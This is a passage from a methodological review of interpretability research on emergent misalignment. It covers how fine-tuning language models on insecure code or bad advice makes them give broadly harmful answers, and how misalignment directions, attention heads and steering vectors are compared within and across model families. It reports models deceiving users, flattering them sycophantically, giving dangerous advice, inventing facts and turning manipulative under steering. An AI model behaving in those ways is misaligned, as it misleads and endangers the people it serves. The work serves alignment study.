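Language models can depend on low-variance directions, as the arithmetic networks did. When the GPT-2 study kept only the 32 highest-variance directions of the final layer, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 29.3 to 269. Cloos and colleagues saw something similar with neural recordings from monkeys that had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. They adjusted random noise until it resembled the recordings. In one dataset, the noise reached a CKA close to 1 with the recordings, but a decoder recovered the monkey's current task less accurately from the noise than from the recordings.

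### Choosing the inputs

One remedy is to use prompts that elicit the behaviour. Suppose a direction is active with strength $c$ on a fraction $p$ of inputs and inactive on the rest. Its variance is $p(1-p)c^2$, which is about 25 times larger at $p=0.5$ than at $p=0.01$. If the other variance stays the same, balancing the examples this way could raise $\varepsilon$ from 0.002 to 0.05.

Li and colleagues give a way to find such prompts before any fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts whose activations in the original model were closer to those of the fine-tuning data (an average rank correlation of −0.73 with distance). But the behaviour is least surprising on the closest prompts, so a study of broad misbehaviour also needs some distant ones.

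With $D=20$, the balanced set would still give a CKA of 0.976. Researchers therefore usually isolate one direction in the layer instead of scoring all of it.

### What a difference of means contains

The meaning of a misalignment direction depends on what differs between the two averages used to compute it. In Haseeb and Tahir's comparison, the responses differ. They ran three models, fine-tuned on medical, financial and sporting advice, on the same pairs of responses, all generated by the medical model. They averaged activations within each response first, so that long responses didn't count more than short ones. They chose layer 23 after measuring how far fine-tuning had moved the activations for ten other prompts along the direction. Adding the direction to the medical model at that layer raised its harmful answers from 12 to 17 out of 20.

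In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) instead holds the text fixed and changes the model. The direction is the fine-tuned model's average activation at the last token of 115 prompts, minus the original model's average on the same prompts. Because this uses no responses, their length and style can't directly affect the direction. But the direction contains everything that fine-tuning changed. Syed's models had been trained on insecure code, and Syed measured whether code appeared in answers to questions that didn't call for it, a different behaviour from giving harmful advice.

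A third method keeps both the model and the response fixed. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write responses under a neutral system prompt (the standing instructions given before a conversation). Nadaf then fed each response back to the model twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The response tokens were identical, so the difference between the two runs reflects how the model represents the speaker. Nadaf kept the four leading directions of these differences instead of their mean.

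| Source | What differs | What stays the same | What else may enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haseeb and Tahir | the response | model and prompt | content, length, style |
| Syed | the model | prompt | any other effect of fine-tuning |
| Nadaf | the system prompt | model and response | the wording of the system prompt |

Pairing the responses leaves the mean difference unchanged but makes it possible to check how well that mean represents the individual pairs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) computes the cosine between each pair's difference and the average direction. If these cosines are low, no single direction describes the pairs well, and comparing two models' averages would provide little information about either model.

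Another option is to compare the whole change that fine-tuning made, by subtracting each model's original activation matrix from its fine-tuned one, using the same texts throughout. In the dilution example, this cancels everything except the new direction, so the new direction makes up all of the remaining matrix instead of a fraction $\varepsilon$. CKA between the Qwen and Olmo change matrices would show whether fine-tuning affected the same texts in both models. It would still miss a shift that is constant across texts, because such a shift has no pattern to compare.

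### Why a shared base raises the cosine

Two fine-tunes of one model start from identical weights, and small updates leave their coordinates nearly aligned, so researchers can compare their directions by cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths. Models from different families need a fitted map between their coordinates, even if their widths match, as those of Qwen2.5-14B and the Olmo model do.

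The convenience of a shared base comes at a price. The original model already distinguishes misaligned text from aligned text, so it has a difference of means $v_0$ before any harmful fine-tuning. Suppose that two fine-tunes add changes $e_1$ and $e_2$, perpendicular to $v_0$ and to each other, and each $r$ times as long as $v_0$. Then

$$\cos(v_0+e_1,\;v_0+e_2)=\frac{1}{1+r^2}.$$

With $r=0.5$ the cosine is 0.8, although the two fine-tunes learned nothing in common. Comparing them with the original model shows this, because each fine-tune has a cosine of 0.89 with $v_0$, higher than its cosine with the other fine-tune. Computing $v_0$ on the same pairs and subtracting it from both fine-tunes' vectors would reduce the cosine between them to zero.

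Syed's difference between fine-tuned and original activations already leaves out $v_0$, but not every effect of the shared base, since both fine-tunes may strengthen the same existing structure. Nadaf found such a structure in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training. The four-dimensional subspaces extracted from four unrelated topics had an average overlap of 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Removing Nadaf's subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the effect wasn't specific to broad misbehaviour.

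If fine-tunes of this model have similar misalignment directions, they may well share part of a mechanism. But they would have inherited it from the same original weights, so their similarity is not evidence that Olmo, which has different weights, has it too.

### Chance cosines in thousands of dimensions

The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has the probability density

$$f(c)\;\propto\;(1-c^2)^{(d-3)/2},$$

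as *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) sets out. Its mean is zero and its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.022 for Qwen's 2,048 dimensions and 0.014 for Olmo's 5,120. A cosine of 0.1 would be about seven standard deviations from zero in Olmo. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) counts a cosine as above the baseline if it exceeds two standard deviations, which here would be 0.028.

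That baseline is far too easy to beat, because real activations don't spread evenly over all dimensions. If random directions followed the layer's variance, their cosines would have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt D$, or 0.22 for $D=20$. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. They built a steering direction for Qwen3-14B from 128 contrasting pairs about sycophancy and measured its cosine with three sets of 320 random directions.

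| How the random directions were made | Standard deviation of the cosine | Share above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| drawn from all dimensions | 0.014 | 0% |
| drawn from the eight directions of most variance | 0.34 | 7.8% |
| averaged from the same pairs, each reversed at random | 0.58 | 25.3% |

Randomly reversing which side of each pair counts as positive should remove the concept. But if most of the differences lie along one line, their average still lies along that line, pointing one way or the other, however many pairs are used. About one in 20 reversed directions had a cosine above 0.87 with the real one.

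A cosine of 0.8 is 57 standard deviations from zero by the first row of the table, but fairly ordinary by the last. Luo and colleagues compared directions within one model, so their figures don't carry over directly to two fine-tunes. They also stress that this overlap doesn't invalidate a test based on reversed pairs, though it limits what the test can distinguish. For two fine-tunes of one base, one could reasonably reverse the same randomly chosen pairs in both models, recompute both directions, and see how often their cosine is as high as the observed one. If it usually is, the observed cosine reflects how similarly the models represent the texts in general, not misalignment in particular.

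### Benign fine-tunes

Fine-tuning on harmless answers shows how much of a change comes from fine-tuning itself. The best control uses the same prompts, settings and random seed, and replaces only the harmful answers. The control model's direction, computed on the same response pairs, also includes the contribution of the shared base model.

As a control, Syed trained one Qwen model on secure code with the same settings used for insecure code. The insecure-code model's direction separated that model's activations from the original model's with 99.6% accuracy. For the secure-code model, accuracy was 50.0% and the effect size was 0.0. Syed takes this as proof that the direction reflects the content of the training data. But an effect size of exactly zero is suspicious, because almost any change to the activations should produce some separation on the prompts used to build the direction. A zero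 would be expected if the secure-code training had left the activations unchanged, and in that case the control shows very little.

Haseeb and Tahir included a fine-tune on good medical advice. It gave no misaligned answers in a pilot of 112, but they did not report how similar its direction was to those of the harmful fine-tunes.

### Length and style

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) warn about response length. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. The model seemed to recover after only about 40 safe examples, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. This looked like evidence that misalignment is shallow and easily reversed.

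The safe answers, which GPT-4o had written, were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. The experiments used a single base model, but they show that a property nobody meant to study, such as answer length, can change the apparent result of fine-tuning.

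The same flaw would distort a misalignment direction. If aligned responses are longer than misaligned ones, the difference of means partly measures length, and the directions from two models can be similar for that reason alone. A simple test is whether the direction separates short harmless answers from long ones. If it does, the aligned and misaligned responses used to compute it need to be better matched for length.

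The format of the training data matters as well. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as small computer programs and insecure code as ordinary advice, keeping the content the same. Across the datasets and models they tested, these changes cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Changing the format also made the directions less similar. So if one model was trained on advice and the other on code, the difference in format alone could explain a low similarity between their directions.

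Rao and colleagues also tracked the direction in which the fine-tuned weights moved. Earlier work had linked a sudden turn in that direction to the onset of misalignment. They saw a turn at step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with a change in the model's answers, and later phases showed no comparable turn. Similar movement in the weights is therefore weak evidence of similar behaviour.

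### Held-out prompts and a ceiling

A direction separates the responses used to build it better than new ones. If the activations of 50 aligned and 50 misaligned responses were pure noise in 2,048 dimensions, the two averages would still differ by chance, and the groups would lie about $\sqrt{2\cdot2048/50}\approx9$ standard deviations apart along the line between them. The gap would vanish on new responses. For a layer with an effective dimension of 20, the false gap shrinks to about 0.9, still large enough to mislead. Haseeb and Tahir avoided this problem by splitting their 69 prompts into 50 for building directions, 10 for choosing the layer and 9 for the final tests, though nine prompts are very few.

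Noise also limits how high the cosine between two models' directions can be. One can estimate this limit by computing a direction twice in the same model, each time from a random half of the pairs. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* reports split-half cosines of at least 0.91 for most directions, but 0.45 to 0.84 for a few. If the noise in the two halves is independent, a split-half cosine of $c$ implies a cosine of $2c/(1+c)$ between two full-sized samples. For $c=0.45$ that is 0.62, so a cosine of 0.6 between two models would be close to the maximum.

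Splitting the pairs captures only the noise from the choice of text. Retraining the same model with a new random seed would also capture the variation between runs. Suppose two misaligned fine-tunes have a cosine of 0.80 with each other, each has a cosine of 0.70 with a benign fine-tune, and repeated runs of one model reach 0.95. The similarity between the misaligned models is then $(0.80-0.70)/(0.95-0.70)=40\%$ of the way from the benign baseline to the ceiling, so the raw cosine of 0.80 makes the result look stronger than it is.

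### Whether the two models misbehave in the same way

All of these controls assume that the models share a behaviour whose mechanism can be compared. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* by splitting emergent misalignment into eight parts: deception, sycophancy, hallucination, discrimination, abusive content, dangerous content, anti-human sentiment, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They fine-tuned eight models separately on each of 13 datasets and tested the resulting 104 models on 3,202 items, leaving out items from the domain of each model's training data.

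If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate afterwards, the shift is

$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r},$$

the share of the available room that the increase uses up. A rise in deception from 60% to 77%, for example, gives a shift of about 0.43. Twelve of the 13 datasets had a benign control with the same prompts, and those controls showed almost no shift. The table gives three models with nearly equal overall shifts, averaged over the datasets.

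| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Hallucination | Sycophancy | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.320 | 0.223 | 0.172 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.200 | 0.116 | 0.083 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.271 | 0.005 | 0.105 |

The usual measure of emergent misalignment is the share of misaligned answers to eight questions from Betley and colleagues. It tracked the overall shift well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but was a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, the largest difference in any one behaviour was typically 0.28. This is hard to dismiss because it is about four times the difference found when one model was retested on resampled items (about 0.07). However, each model had only one training run, so some of the 0.28 could be variation between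 runs. Using language models to judge the answers could also have affected the behaviour profiles, as could fine-tuning making some models less coherent or less capable.

The benchmark included neither Qwen2.5-3B nor Olmo-3.1-32B, and their overall rates of harmful answers don't show whether they give the same kinds of harmful answers. If Qwen mostly recommends dangerous treatments and Olmo mostly deceives, a direction built from all of their misaligned answers would average over different behaviours in each model. A researcher could first measure which misaligned behaviours each model shows, then build a separate direction for each behaviour they have in common. If the models share a mechanism for dangerous advice, Qwen's dangerous-advice direction, mapped into Olmo's space, should match Olmo's dangerous-advice direction better than Olmo's deception direction.

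## Comparisons of misaligned models within and across families

Most comparisons of misaligned models use fine-tunes of one base model, whose activations can be compared without fitting a map between them. The results can support three different claims. Two models share a representation if they encode the difference between aligned and misaligned answers along corresponding directions. They share components if the same attention heads or layers help produce the misaligned answers. Their parts are interchangeable if a direction or activation from one model has the expected effect in the other.

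### A convergent misalignment direction

In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues extracted misalignment directions from Qwen2.5 models that had become misaligned on different datasets. Li and colleagues report that the cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8, and Soligo's group concluded that the models converge on one representation of misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir report that interventions based on the direction suppressed misaligned answers across models, so the effects seemed partly interchangeable too.

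Nadaf found similar convergence with a better baseline, using three published fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct trained on bad medical, financial and sporting advice. Nadaf measured how each fine-tune had shifted the model's activations. The three shifts scored 0.90 on an index of how far they point the same way, while matched random changes to the weights scored 0.11. This is stronger evidence of a shared representation than a raw cosine, because a shift leaves out how the original model already encoded misaligned text.

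All of these comparisons used models fine-tuned on advice. Li and colleagues tested whether the directions still agree when the training data look different. They compared fine-tunes on advice with fine-tunes on insecure code, and also used a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a liking for badly tuned recorders. The table gives the cosines between the resulting directions in Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. For two of the comparisons in the table, they rewrote medical advice and aesthetic preferences as small programs.

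| Base model | Training data of the two fine-tunes | Mean cosine | Range over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | medical advice, aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | medical advice, medical advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
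| Qwen | medical advice, aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

They then tested whether the directions were interchangeable in Olmo. Removing a direction $u$ of length one from an activation $h$ leaves

$$h'=h-(u^\top h)\,u.$$

Removing the medical model's own direction at layer 32 reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, and removing the insecure-code direction instead raised the rate to 15.28%.

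The rise is surprising, because the two directions are nearly perpendicular. If $v$ is the medical direction, the activation's position along it becomes

$$v^\top h'=v^\top h-(u^\top h)(u^\top v).$$

With a cosine of −0.04, the position changes by only 4% of the activation's component along $u$, which would matter only if this component were very large. Otherwise the insecure-code direction must affect the medical model in some other way, perhaps by helping to suppress misaligned answers. The measure counts only coherent answers, so incoherent output doesn't explain the increase. But Li and colleagues give no result for a random direction, so it isn't clear that the increase is related to insecure code.

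### Format, content and training method

Li and colleagues conclude that a convergent direction may not exist in all settings. Their results support this, but they also support the original claim for advice and ordinary chat, and extend it to Olmo, whose medical and financial directions agree about as well as Qwen's medical and aesthetic ones.

Format can't be the only thing that matters. Rewriting the aesthetic preferences as code took their cosine with the medical direction from 0.80 to −0.12, but rewriting the medical advice as code left a cosine of 0.46 with the original, so some of the harmful content's contribution survived the change of format. Noise may account for part of both drops, because changing the format also reduced the number of misaligned answers, and an average over fewer answers is less accurate. But noise alone would pull the cosines towards zero, and those in the last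 row of the table are negative at every layer.

The text used to compute the averages could also have lowered the cosine. In a later experiment, Li and colleagues extracted directions from each fine-tuned model's own answers. If they did the same here, each model's average came from different text. A model trained on code may put code in its misaligned answers, in which case part of the low cosine would reflect the difference between code and prose. Comparing two models fine-tuned on code would help, because a high cosine would suggest that code-trained models converge on their own direction. The published comparisons don't include such a pair.

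The training method is another possible cause. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weights and learns a small correction to them, whereas full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code both ways. With LoRA, 3.4% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% with full fine-tuning. The activations shifted toward the misalignment direction with the smallest LoRA correction (cosine 0.17) and away from it with full fine-tuning (cosine −0.10).

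Li and colleagues used full fine-tuning throughout, so their insecure-code models may have made unusually little use of the direction that advice-trained models share. That can't be the whole explanation, because their insecure-code models still misbehaved, averaging 28 out of 100 for harmfulness on ordinary chat prompts across four base models.

Nadaf's work suggests that the original model could support convergence across formats. Nadaf found that, before any harmful training, the model's reckless-speaker subspaces overlapped across code and three kinds of advice. Code overlapped with the kinds of advice about as much as they did with one another. A model may therefore represent a reckless programmer much as it represents a reckless doctor, but training on insecure code may make less use of that representation.

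The reckless-speaker subspace can produce misalignment by itself. Adding it to the original model with increasing strength raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 45.4%, while a random vector of the same length produced none. But removing it from a misaligned fine-tuned model while the model wrote its answers eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Either other mechanisms also cause the fine-tuned model's misalignment, or removing the subspace while the model writes is too weak an intervention.

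The misalignment direction also only partly predicts which answers will be most harmful. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of eight questions, which hardly changed their meaning but changed how harmful the answers were. They tested whether an activation's position along the misalignment direction predicted those changes. The rank correlation was 0.34 for a Qwen2.5 model trained on medical advice, 0.69 for a Qwen3.5 model trained on insecure code, and −0.06 for a Gemma model also trained on insecure code. A direction fitted to the harmfulness scores did better in each case (0.53, 0.75 and 0.55). The average difference between good and bad answers could be very similar in two models even if they differ in what makes a particular answer harmful.

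### Shared attention heads

Haseeb and Tahir asked which components produce the misalignment directions in their medical, financial and sports models, all LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B. For each attention head, they ran the original model on a prompt, replaced that head's output with the fine-tuned model's, and measured how far the activation at layer 23 turned towards the misalignment direction. They ranked all 368 heads in the earlier layers by this measure for each fine-tune.

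Heads 1 and 4 in layer 21 and head 3 in layer 18 (counting from zero) were in the top five for all three models. Three random sets of five would share about 0.001 heads on average, or 0.01 if they all came from the six layers that contain the selected heads, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the overlap. Together, the top five heads produced 22% of the full turn towards the misalignment direction in the medical model, 48% in the financial model and 52% in the sports model. The rest must come from other heads, from MLP layers, or from combinations that this test misses.

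To see whether the heads affect behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with those of the original model while the fine-tuned model wrote answers. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Misaligned answers | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, unchanged | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
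| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads replaced (average) | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |
| Advantage over random, 95% interval (points) | 1.7 to 20.2 | 31.9 to 53.9 | 19.7 to 44.7 |

The answers remained coherent, and the models did about as well as before on 30 simple mathematics questions. The effect is large for the financial and sports models and much less certain for the medical one. Each percentage comes from 16 answers to each of nine prompts, so the results may not hold for other questions.

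This experiment doesn't isolate the shared heads, because each model's five include two that are not in all three lists. A second experiment used only the three shared heads. Haseeb and Tahir took their outputs from one fine-tuned model and inserted them into another. They measured each model's preference $S$ for a fixed misaligned response over an aligned one, as the difference in average log-probability per token. The share of the heads' effect that the donor model restores is

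$$R=\frac{S_{\text{donor heads}}-S_{\text{original heads}}}{S_{\text{own heads}}-S_{\text{original heads}}}.$$

For example, the financial model's average preference was 0.013 with its own heads, −0.107 with the original model's and −0.037 with the medical model's. Putting these averages into the formula gives $0.070/0.120\approx0.58$. Haseeb and Tahir instead averaged the ratios for each prompt and got 0.59. Across the six pairs, $R$ ranged from 0.59 to 1.19, where 1 means the donor's heads work as well as the model's own.

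The study supports the claim that the models share components, and the second experiment supports the claim that these components have partly interchangeable effects. However, $R$ measures a preference between two given responses, and all the responses came from the medical model. Nobody has shown that swapping these heads restores misbehaviour when a model writes its own answers.

The overlap may also arise because the three fine-tunes started from the same weights and used the same optimizer seed and data format. If these heads already affected tone or caution in the original Qwen model, training on any kind of bad advice might change them first. A fine-tune on good medical advice is a partial control. Replacing the top five heads from the bad-medical-advice model in this control changed its preference by only 0.004, so harmless medical training did not give those heads a similar effect.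 It would also be worth ranking the heads in the control and in a model trained on insecure code.

### Models that share only their pretraining

Drake and Eberstadt tested a slightly more distant pair. They extracted a misalignment direction from one Qwen2.5 checkpoint and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second checkpoint then gave 2.83% misaligned answers, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small but suggests that the direction remains partly interchangeable after the models' later training diverges. Drake and Eberstadt describe the direction as partly shared rather than a single universal axis.

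They also found that the direction's role depends on the training data. Removing a model's own direction cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10% in one experiment. But when they pushed the activations away from the direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%. Random directions of the same length did not cause this rise. They think the optimizer compensated for the push. So even if two models have matching directions, the same intervention during training could reduce misalignment in one and increase it in the other.

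### Mapping directions between families

The models above all share their pretraining and their coordinates. Syed fine-tuned models from four different families (Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Ministral-3-3B) on the same insecure code. Each original model included code in 4 of its answers to 115 prompts, most of which were unrelated to programming. After fine-tuning, that number rose to between 43 and 76.

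Subtracting each model's own direction at the last layer removed code from between 21 and 51 answers, depending on the model. In the Qwen, Llama and Ministral models, random directions of the same length changed at most two answers. Adding the direction to the original models did almost nothing, except in Qwen, where answers with code rose from 4 to 14. So these directions help maintain the behaviour but are mostly not enough to start it.

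To carry a direction from one family to another, Syed fitted a ridge map $W$ from the source's activations $X$ to the target's activations $Y$ on the 115 prompts. The mapped direction is

$$vW = vX^\top(XX^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}\,Y,$$

with $v$ written as a row and $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty. Everything before $Y$ works out to a list of 115 weights, so the mapped direction is always a weighted sum of the target's own activation vectors. With far more units than prompts, the map can fit almost perfectly even if the models have little in common.

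Syed then measured how accurately each mapped direction separated the target's fine-tuned activations from its original ones (guessing gives 50%). Syed also subtracted each direction and measured how much less code the target's answers contained.

| Source → target | Accuracy (95% interval) | Answers with code, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen → Llama | 77% (67–83) | 79 → 33 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 77% (64–85) | 70 → 27 |
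| Qwen → Ministral | 72% (65–80) | 55 → 30 |
| Gemma → Llama | 87% (75–93) | 79 → 56 |
| Gemma → Ministral | 90% (84–93) | 55 → 35 |
| Ministral → Llama | 92% (74–93) | 82 → 69 |
| Ministral → Qwen | 85% (67–87) | 72 → 71 |
| Llama → Qwen | 75% (68–81) | 70 → 70 |
| Llama → Ministral | 80% (69–84) | 55 → 55 |
| Llama → Gemma | 93% (8–97) | 49 → 49 |
| Ministral → Gemma | 90% (20–97) | 50 → 50 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 23% (4–97) | 49 → 49 |

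Accuracy poorly predicts a direction's effect on behaviour. The direction from Ministral separated Qwen's activations better than the one from Gemma, but it removed code from only one answer, while Gemma's removed it from 43. The maps into Gemma were very unstable. An accuracy of 23% is well below chance, so the mapped direction pointed the wrong way, and reversing it would have given about 77%.

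Six of the twelve directions reduced the number of answers with code by 13 to 46. In all six cases, a random direction of the same length had at least half as much effect, and in five of them a direction perpendicular to the mapped one did too. Syed concludes that the transferred directions affect behaviour without specifically targeting misalignment. The experiment is therefore not good evidence that the effects are interchangeable.

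Although both sets of tests used the same target models, layers and prompts, random directions had almost no effect at the length of the model's own direction and a large effect at the length of a mapped one. A simple explanation is that some mapped directions were so long that subtracting anything of that length disrupted the model. Syed suggests instead that the models may be sensitive to disturbances near their misalignment axis, but a random direction in more than a thousand dimensions rarely lies near any particular axis. Excessive length would also fit the differences between sources. Syed's directions separated fine-tuned from original activations by 614 standard deviations in Gemma and 95 in Qwen, but by only 24 in Ministral and 19 in Llama. Only the directions from Gemma and Qwen had large effects in other models, and those from Llama had none. Repeating the test at a length where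 random directions have no effect would show whether anything specific transfers.

The separation accuracies are the only remaining support for a shared representation, and they are weak because Syed fitted and tested the maps on the same prompts and did not report how well a random source direction performs after mapping. The failure to find a specific effect isn't evidence of different mechanisms either, since a better map might have produced one.

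### Sycophancy through a crosscoder

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, had more success with a different kind of translation. They trained a crosscoder, a single dictionary of latents for several models, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They reserved 5% of the latents for each model and let the two share the rest. They then took vectors for sycophancy, evil and hallucination from Llama by contrasting its activations under opposite instructions. Neither model had any harmful fine-tuning.

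To translate a vector $v^A$ from Llama, they found the ten shared latents whose Llama decoder directions $d_i^A$ were most similar to it. They then averaged the same latents' Qwen directions:

$$v^B=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,d_i^B}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\cos(d_i^A,\,v^A),$$

and rescaled the result to the length of $v^A$. With the translated sycophancy vector, Qwen flattered the user and agreed too readily, much as Llama did with the original. The evil vector made Llama nihilistic and Qwen manipulative. With the hallucination vector, both models invented Nobel Prize winners.

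These results support interchangeable effects across families, but the only evidence is example responses. Jiralerspong and Bricken did not report results for ten random latents or for the ten latents for a different trait. Syed's results show why such controls are necessary, although a random disturbance seems less likely to produce flattery than to remove code from an answer.

The translation keeps only part of each vector. For sycophancy, the ten cosines range from 0.22 to 0.38. If the latents' directions were perpendicular, the ten latents would account for about 62% of the vector's squared length, but they probably overlap, so the true share is probably lower. The latents seem to be components of the behaviour. Those for sycophancy include emotional first-person language, sarcasm, marketing copy and offers of help, and those for hallucination include formal and corporate prose. Llama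 and Qwen may share representations of these styles without sharing whatever normally makes either model flatter a user or invent a fact.

Vectors from instructions may also be a poor substitute for emergent misalignment. Li and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with original models told to be evil. In the fine-tuned models, harmfulness again fell with distance from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75. In the instructed models, the average was −0.08, but individual models differed widely. The correlation was 0.69 for Gemma and −0.66 for Olmo, almost the same as Olmo's −0.65 after fine-tuning. By this test, evil behavior from instructions resembles emergent misalignment in Olmo but not in Gemma.

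The crosscoder also produced a result that seems to favour different mechanisms. Many of the latents reserved for one model, including those for hacking and medical misinformation, had a close counterpart among the latents reserved for the other. Both models refuse requests involving these topics in similar ways, and Jiralerspong and Bricken speculate that they do so through different internal mechanisms.

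An equally good explanation is that the method failed to match latents that do correspond. Each model had about 6,550 reserved latents to fill, whether or not the models had that many real differences. Jiralerspong and Bricken's separate test of exclusivity has a similar weakness. They used an affine map to transfer a latent's direction to the other model and checked whether it had the same effect there. One latent for floating islands failed completely. It made Llama write about islands but made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user", even though Qwen presumably has some representation of islands. The map's constant offset, which Bello and colleagues also included, might have caused such failures.

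### Size and family

Qwen2.5-3B and Olmo-3.1-32B differ in both size and family, and few of the comparisons so far help to separate the two.

| Study | Families | Sizes | What it compared between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haseeb and Tahir | Qwen2.5 | 3B | heads and their outputs |
| Nadaf | Qwen2.5 | 14B | shifts in activations |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Qwen2.5 | mainly 32B, some 7B and 14B | effect of a transplanted direction |
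| Li and colleagues | Qwen, Olmo, Gemma | mostly 14B to 32B | directions, within one base model at a time |
| Syed | Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, Llama 3.2, Ministral 3 | 1B to 3B, one per family | mapped directions |
| Jiralerspong and Bricken | Llama 3.1, Qwen3 | 8B each | translated vectors |

Jiralerspong and Bricken varied the family and kept the size constant, but did not use misaligned fine-tunes. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) has a similar design with misaligned models. It describes a search for SAE latents that influence misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, followed by steering tests in each. Finding such latents separately in three models would show that each model has latents that can steer the behaviour, but not that the latents correspond across models. In Syed's study every family has a different size, so a difference between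 Llama and Ministral could come from family or size.

The best evidence on size alone comes from Qwen2.5. Nadaf prevented misalignment in the 14B model by removing the reckless-speaker subspace throughout fine-tuning. According to Nadaf, Drake and Eberstadt tried a similar intervention at two other sizes, with a different fine-tuning method, and misalignment fell in both. These results suggest that such a representation contributes to misalignment at several sizes within one family. They don't show that the larger models use the same representation, since nobody mapped the directions between sizes.

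Size may also affect whether the behaviour appears at all. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, and a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity. The two were DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters, so the effects of size and family are again hard to separate. The result also seems at odds with the high rates that Haseeb and Tahir found in a 3-billion-parameter model, though differences in data, training or criteria may explain this. Training length is one possible explanation, because the models learned their narrow task before they became misaligned, and stopping training early usually avoided the misalignment.

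Li and colleagues have already trained models that would allow a cleaner test. They used full fine-tuning to train Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B for three epochs on the same 5,000 examples of bad medical advice. Mapping the misalignment direction between the two Qwen models would test the effect of size, and mapping it from the larger Qwen model to Olmo would test the effect of family at almost the same size.
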